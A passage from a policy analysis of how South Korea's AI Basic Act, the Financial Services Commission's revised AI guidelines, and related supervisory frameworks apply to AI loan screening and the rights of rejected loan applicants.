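The largest remaining gap is in decisions where an employee plays a minor part. The applicant can find out which bureau data led to the refusal, but may have no right to learn how the bank's model weighed that data. Applicants also have to ask for an explanation, and as Kang warned, they are unlikely to do so if they don't know about the AI. A notice in a loan guide about the right to an explanation helps, but it doesn't tell applicants that an AI has assessed them.

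None of these laws gives applicants a clear way to challenge the model itself. They can dispute the data and, in some cases, discriminatory contract terms. It is mostly up to the lender and its supervisor to judge whether the model is fair or accurate.

### Plans to amend the law

The government would rather clarify existing rules than add new ones. 김 (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that the national AI committee adopted its framework of amending existing laws first because of the growing number of AI bills. Members of the current National Assembly had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years.

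The framework promises companies clearer standards rather than extra duties, except where misuse of AI creates a real danger to people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights that existing law cannot deal with. Advocates for loan applicants could try to use this exception, but the government can reply that the Credit Information Act already deals with automated lending.

MSIT is also preparing changes to the AI Basic Act. In March 2026 it set up a study group of about 50 people, with sections for legal scholars, industry and civil society. A smaller group began drafting specific articles in September (이나연, 2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*). The smaller group may write two versions of an article where opinions are sharply divided. MSIT planned to pursue the reform in the last quarter of the year. A ZDNet Korea headline from March lists deployers among the subjects under review. This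 could be the most important part of the reform for loan applicants, since a duty on deployers would cover the banks that MSIT's reading leaves out.

Industry is pushing for the opposite. If lawmakers responded to the federation by exempting all internal AI, they would turn MSIT's disputed reading into law. They could avoid this by exempting only internal uses that don't affect people outside the company, such as summarising documents, and keeping loan screening within the Act. On 16 November the government said it would supplement the Act to support business innovation, according to a headline linked from 김's report on the seminar where Kang spoke. At the same seminar, Jeong, the National Assembly researcher, urged lawmakers to assess the social and economic effects of any new rule before adopting it.

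The government's wider plans offer applicants less. The national AI action plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations. Its summary of regulatory reform is about making it easier to train AI on personal data and copyrighted works. The plan also asks the data protection authority to prepare safeguards by the end of 2027 for high-impact AI that learns from personal information, but these are meant to prevent leaks. The FSC is considering changes to the Credit Information Act that MLex's *South Korea seeks to reform consent framework for personal credit information* describes as concerning consent to data use.

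The broadcasting and media regulator is drafting a separate law to protect users of AI services. 서효빈 (2026) reported in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* on 30 November that the proposal covers generative, conversational and companion AI, as well as AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. It would adjust duplicate duties where a company has already taken equivalent measures under another law. One lawyer at the discussion of the proposal wanted companies to bear the burden of proof when someone claims that AI harmed them. That would greatly help a rejected loan applicant, but the draft is designed for people who use AI services, and a loan applicant may never use one.

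## How the FSC revised its AI guidelines

The FSC's guidelines cover a bank's own loan-screening model, which falls outside the AI Basic Act as MSIT interprets it. They include much of what the Act requires of operators, such as human oversight and risk management. But they are voluntary, so a rejected applicant has little to rely on if the bank chooses not to follow them.

### The 2021 guidelines

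The FSC published its first AI guidelines on 8 July 2021. A team of seven researchers led by Ko Hak-soo of Seoul National University had written a draft, and six trade associations had commented on it. The commission's explanatory paper, *금융분야 AI 가이드라인 및 주요 검토 필요사항* (2021), describes the guidelines as "weak regulation". The FSC preferred a code of best practice to a law because it wanted to encourage AI, and because the Credit Information Act and other statutes already provided some basic controls. It planned to consider legislation once AI was more widely used.

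The 2021 guidelines, *금융분야 AI 운영 가이드라인*, applied to financial companies that used AI directly or indirectly to provide their services, and to non-financial companies that used it for related services such as credit evaluation. They excluded AI that had no effect on customers, such as software for managing staff. Coverage depended on the AI's effect on the customer, not on who received the AI, so a bank's loan model was covered whether the bank built it or bought it.

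The strictest controls were for "high-risk services", which could seriously threaten a person's interests, safety or freedom. The FSC gave credit evaluation, loan screening and insurance underwriting as examples, but let each company judge its own services. A company offering a high-risk service was meant to:

- set up internal controls and an approval procedure, with a named officer responsible for approval;
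- try to make the system's results explainable, starting at the development stage;
- check an outside developer's plans in advance and agree on what to do if consumers were harmed.

Companies running customer-facing AI were also meant to tell customers about it, along with their legal rights and how to complain. The FSC's paper includes the right to an explanation under Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act in what customers should be told. This suggests that the FSC had credit scoring in mind, although a bank could argue that its scoring model isn't customer-facing because customers never see it.

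The paper also recommends measuring fairness in loan screening by comparing recall between groups. Recall here is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model correctly identifies as creditworthy. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 in the first group and 500 in the second are creditworthy. If the model approves 720 and 450 of these creditworthy applicants and rejects everyone else, recall is 90% in both groups, so the model passes. But its approval rates are 72% and 45%, so it would fail a test of equal approval rates, which the FSC suggested for services meant to widen access to finance.

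The recall test is hard to apply because a bank only finds out whether people repay if it lends to them.

### From the first announcement to June 2026

The FSC announced the revision on 12 December 2024, two weeks before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Commission Supports Use of 'Open Source AI' on Internal Networks* reports that the FSC revised the guidelines because of generative AI and stronger internal control rules for financial companies. The announcement included the seven principles at the centre of the new guidelines, so the FSC had settled their basic structure before the Act became law.

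The Act mattered more later in the revision. On 22 December 2025 the Korea Institute of Finance, a research institute, presented its findings on how to revise the guidelines. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Vice Chairman Kwon Daeyoung of the FSC*, the commission then planned to take account of the Act's secondary rules and guidelines and put the revision into effect in the first quarter of 2026. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) describes the draft as a response to generative AI and the Act.

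The FSC missed that target by almost three months. It presented the final guidelines on 18 June 2026, and they took effect on 22 June. The FSC did not explain the delay when it announced them, but MSIT was still working on its own rules for high-impact AI in early 2026, which may have contributed.

### The seven principles

The FSC organised its 2021 guidelines by the stages of an AI system, from planning to monitoring, and organised the new ones by principle. The table combines the FSC's June summary with details of the late-2025 draft from *Environmental Shifts for AI in Finance*, a column by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee in the Korea Economic Daily.

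| Principle | What a company should do |
|---|---|
| Governance | Involve the chief executive, assign responsibilities, and set up a top decision-making body and an independent unit for AI risk |
| Legality | Identify the financial and AI laws that apply, write them into internal rules and check compliance regularly |
| Auxiliary means | Use AI to assist employees, who supervise it and answer for the final decision |
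| Reliability | Use trustworthy data and models |
| Financial stability | Minimise risks to the financial system, from design and training onwards |
| Good faith | Put consumers' interests first |
| Security | Set security standards and keep reviewing and improving them |

MLex's *South Korea revises finance-sector AI guidelines to reflect new risks* (2026) adds that the guidelines call for checks for fairness and bias, controls on explainability, and consumer safeguards. The FSC's 2021 guidelines called for telling customers about AI, but the FSC did not mention this in its summary of the principles. The consumer safeguards may include such a notice.

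The stability principle could matter in lending if many banks bought similar models and all stopped lending to the same kind of borrower at once. It is less clear how the good faith principle applies, because an applicant usually wants the loan, but getting one they can't repay isn't in their interest.

The auxiliary-means principle could change lending the most. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Fully Support AX in Finance* (2026) reports that the guidelines leave final decisions, and responsibility for them, with employees and executives. Taken literally, this means a lender shouldn't let a model refuse a loan by itself. That could help a freelance translator whose irregular income the model undervalues, since a loan officer might notice that the income is steady over a whole year.

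But the principle could also deprive applicants of their right to an explanation under Article 36-2, which may not apply when an employee is involved. The FSC could avoid this by asking banks to offer the same explanation whether or not an employee took part.

It is also unclear how much the employee has to do. According to Bae, Kim & Lee, the draft lets roles vary with the importance and risk of the task, so a bank might review large loans carefully and small ones only briefly. Libatique (2026) notes in *FSC sets human accountability standards for financial sector AI* that the guidelines don't specify how a company should organise this accountability internally.

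### Scope and the link to the Act

The revised guidelines cover every financial company that uses AI, according to 법무법인 세종's *세종 Financial Regulation Review* (2026). They also cover non-financial companies whose AI results could affect financial transactions. Neither the law firm nor the FSC mentions an exception for AI that a company builds for itself. A bank's loan model therefore falls within the guidelines whether the bank builds it or buys it. A credit bureau that sells AI-made scores should also be covered, since those scores affect who gets a loan.

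Each company decides how far to follow the guidelines. The FSC recommends that it consider its staff and resources, how widely it uses AI and how risky the service is. This flexibility makes sense for a small fintech company that uses a chatbot, but it also lets a large bank decide how much protection its loan applicants receive.

For high-impact AI, the FSC expects companies to follow the AI Basic Act's own requirements. But neither this expectation nor the legality principle can make a bank an AI business operator. A bank that is an operator can't satisfy the Act just by following the guidelines, because they are not law and the Act's equivalence rule doesn't cover them.

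### The AI risk management framework

The FSS's AI risk management framework (AI RMF) gives companies a method for putting the principles into practice. The FSS announced a draft on 15 January 2026, also with a first-quarter target, but in June the FSC was still describing the framework as something the FSS would provide alongside the guidelines. It has three parts:

- **Governance.** A company sets up a decision-making body, a dedicated risk unit and internal rules. The head of the decision-making body reports regularly to the chief executive.
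- **Risk assessment.** The company scores each AI service against the measurable parts of the seven principles and gives it a risk grade.
- **Risk control.** The company applies stricter controls to riskier services. For "ultra-high-risk" AI, it reconsiders whether to launch the service at all.

Under the January draft, Digital Today reports, AI that is high-impact under the Act, such as loan screening, counts as high-risk regardless of the grade the company's own assessment gives it. This may be the most useful link between the Act and the financial rules. Whether AI is high-impact depends on the system and its use, not on who operates it, so the classification should work even for a bank that the Act doesn't bind.

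The bank could still argue that its system doesn't affect applicants enough to be high-impact. It could also decline to use the framework. The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Supervisory Service to Implement AI Risk Management in the Financial Sector* reports that companies may strengthen the framework, relax it or apply only parts of it.

Voluntary rules seem to have achieved little by April 2025, when the FSS surveyed 118 financial companies, nearly four years after the first guidelines. Only 25% of the banks (five), 7.5% of the insurers (four) and 2.7% of the securities firms (one) had a decision-making body for AI. About 85% of the companies had not set AI ethics principles or risk management standards, both of which were recommended in the 2021 guidelines. Some of the companies may not have used AI in ways that affected customers, in which case the guidelines didn't apply.

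The FSS plans to promote good examples and to check how the framework is working at companies that adopt it. This gives adopters some reason to take the framework seriously, but could also discourage other companies from adopting it.

### Testing by the Financial Security Institute

The AI RMF relies on companies to assess themselves. On 12 August 2026, the FSI announced plans to add an outside assessment. The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Security Institute Develops Financial AI Safety Evaluation System* (2026) describes the assessment's ten items. Six concern safety, including attacks on AI systems and the security of models from outside suppliers. The other four concern reliability: model performance, data quality, fairness and bias, and explainability.

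The reliability items would be the most relevant to loan applicants. Evaluators will check how a company manages bias while its model is in use, whether it explains its AI decisions to end users, and whether it has procedures for objections and redress. A good result would show that a bank has a complaints procedure, but not that it decided a particular application correctly. If "end users" means the bank's own loan officers, the explanations might not reach applicants, a problem the Act also has.

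The FSI scheduled pilots for the second half of 2026 and plans to start full evaluations in 2027, first for its member companies and perhaps later for all financial companies. It drew on the FSC guidelines, the AI RMF and the AI Basic Act to write the criteria. According to MLex's *South Korean agency develops financial sector AI safety-assessment framework* (2026), the FSI wants the system to be used for verification and certification under the Act. If it succeeds, a bank might show one certificate to both MSIT and its financial supervisors, but certification would not by itself determine whether the bank is an operator.

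### Coordination with MSIT

The FSC's announcements show little direct coordination with MSIT. They do show that the financial bodies adapted to MSIT's rules. The commission said in December 2025 that it would take the Act's secondary rules into account, and the FSS and FSI both refer to the Act in their own frameworks. But when the FSC presented the final guidelines in June, it did not mention consulting the ministry, sharing a committee with it or agreeing with it on which loan systems are high-impact. Officials may well have talked in private.

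The question matters for the new helpdesk, which the FSC promised would quickly help financial companies with AI problems. A bank might ask the helpdesk whether a loan model is high-impact, but it is MSIT that confirms this under the Act, so the bank could end up asking both. A joint statement from the FSC and MSIT on when a lender is an operator would be more useful than separate advice from each.

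### Criticism from researchers

Researchers disagree about whether the guidelines need more force. In March 2025, while the FSC was still revising them, Noh Seong-ho of the Korea Capital Market Institute complained that most financial AI guidelines didn't clearly define violations or sanctions. The Asia Business Daily's *Capital Research Institute* reports that Noh also wanted better follow-up when a service breaks the guidelines, such as withdrawing the service and compensating people for damage. Noh worried about innovation too, because abstract principles take time to interpret and overlap with existing supervisory rules.

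Seo Jeong-ho of the Korea Institute of Finance has argued against punishing companies merely for not following guidelines. In August 2026, 아이뉴스24's *"AI 과잉규제, 금융 혁신 위축…자율 거버넌스 유도해야"* reported Seo's concern that complicated assessments would delay new services and encourage companies to treat compliance as a formality. Employees might also use outside AI tools without approval, which could leak customers' data.

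These concerns are reasonable for chatbots and office software. They are less persuasive for loan screening, where finding a model that wrongly rejects people may justify a delay of some weeks. Seo does want some firm rules, however. Seo proposes that the authorities specify minimum requirements for explainability, and that companies use their responsibility maps to name the person responsible for each stage of an AI system. The law already requires those maps, so the second proposal would give part of the voluntary system a legal basis.

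Yeon Tae-hoon, also of the Korea Institute of Finance, has a narrower complaint that companies could read the guidelines as letting an AI ethics committee deliberate and vote on management matters. 아이뉴스24's *금융지주 AI 활용 확대⋯금융연 "이사회 중심 위험 감독체계 구축해야"* reported on 5 December 2026 that Yeon would make the committee an independent adviser on ethics and leave project approval and risk management to other bodies. The board would hear separately from the people developing AI and the people managing its risks. If it heard only from the developers, it might learn how much faster a loan model is without learning which applicants the model rejects.

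Yeon cites DBS in Singapore, where a technology committee handles AI policy and a risk committee handles the business risks, and JPMorgan, which uses its existing risk and audit committees. Yeon would let Korean companies choose their own structure as long as they follow the principles. The wording of the guidelines still matters, because Yeon expects many companies to copy whatever the guidelines suggest.

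On 23 June, the day after the guidelines took effect, the FSC's digital finance director, Jeong Seon-in, told a forum that the commission would keep adding to the seven principles and would consider supervision specifically for AI. Digital Today's *Finance industry needs lower network segregation and infrastructure barriers* reports that Chae Sang-mi, a business professor at Ewha Womans University, called at the same forum for continuous checks on AI, with audit standards for operating logs and records of model changes. Such records could help an applicant who complains months after a refusal, when the bank may have already replaced the model.

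### The plan for AI agents

The FSC's newest plans are mainly about AI agents that carry out transactions for customers. On 1 December 2026 it announced changes to rules written with human behaviour in mind. According to 아이뉴스24's *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질*, the FSC will write conduct rules for applying the Financial Consumer Protection Act's sales principles to AI services. It also intends to clarify what an AI may do and who is liable when something goes wrong. A task force of officials and industry representatives, led by the FSC's vice chair, will work out the details in five groups, one of them on conduct rules and standards.

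Trials of AI agents will begin in January 2027 with transfers between a customer's own accounts, according to *'AI가 대신 이체' 내년 1월 실증…금융위, '지급지시업' 신설 추진* (김, 2026). This is a cautious start because the money stays with the customer even if the agent makes a mistake. The FSC also wants to create a new type of license for companies that pass on payment instructions without holding the money. The FSI is testing security criteria for agents and plans to use them formally from 2027, as 전자신문 reports in *금융보안원, 금융권 AI 에이전트 보안 평가기준 마련*.

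AI agents fit poorly with the principle that AI should only assist employees. The FSC seems to have expected this, since it limited the principle to the "current stage" of AI when it presented the guidelines.

Libatique treats the guidelines as an interim step while binding rules are considered, but the June remarks behind this view were about AI agents that recommend products, sign customers up and make payments. The FSC did not announce a plan to make the guidelines' loan-screening standards binding, even though it had raised the possibility of legislation in 2021. It is unclear whether the new conduct rules will have legal force.

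The December plan could still affect loan applicants by changing how lenders use their data. The FSC wants to relax the requirement for separate advance consent to each use of personal credit information, and to let financial companies share some information with affiliates and strategic partners. It also plans new guidelines on protecting this information. The changes might help lenders assess people with short credit histories more accurately, but they could also spread an error in one company's records to more lenders.

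The conduct rules would probably help a customer persuaded by an AI to take an unsuitable loan. They would do less for someone refused a loan by an AI, because sales principles mostly govern how a company sells a product, not how it chooses borrowers.
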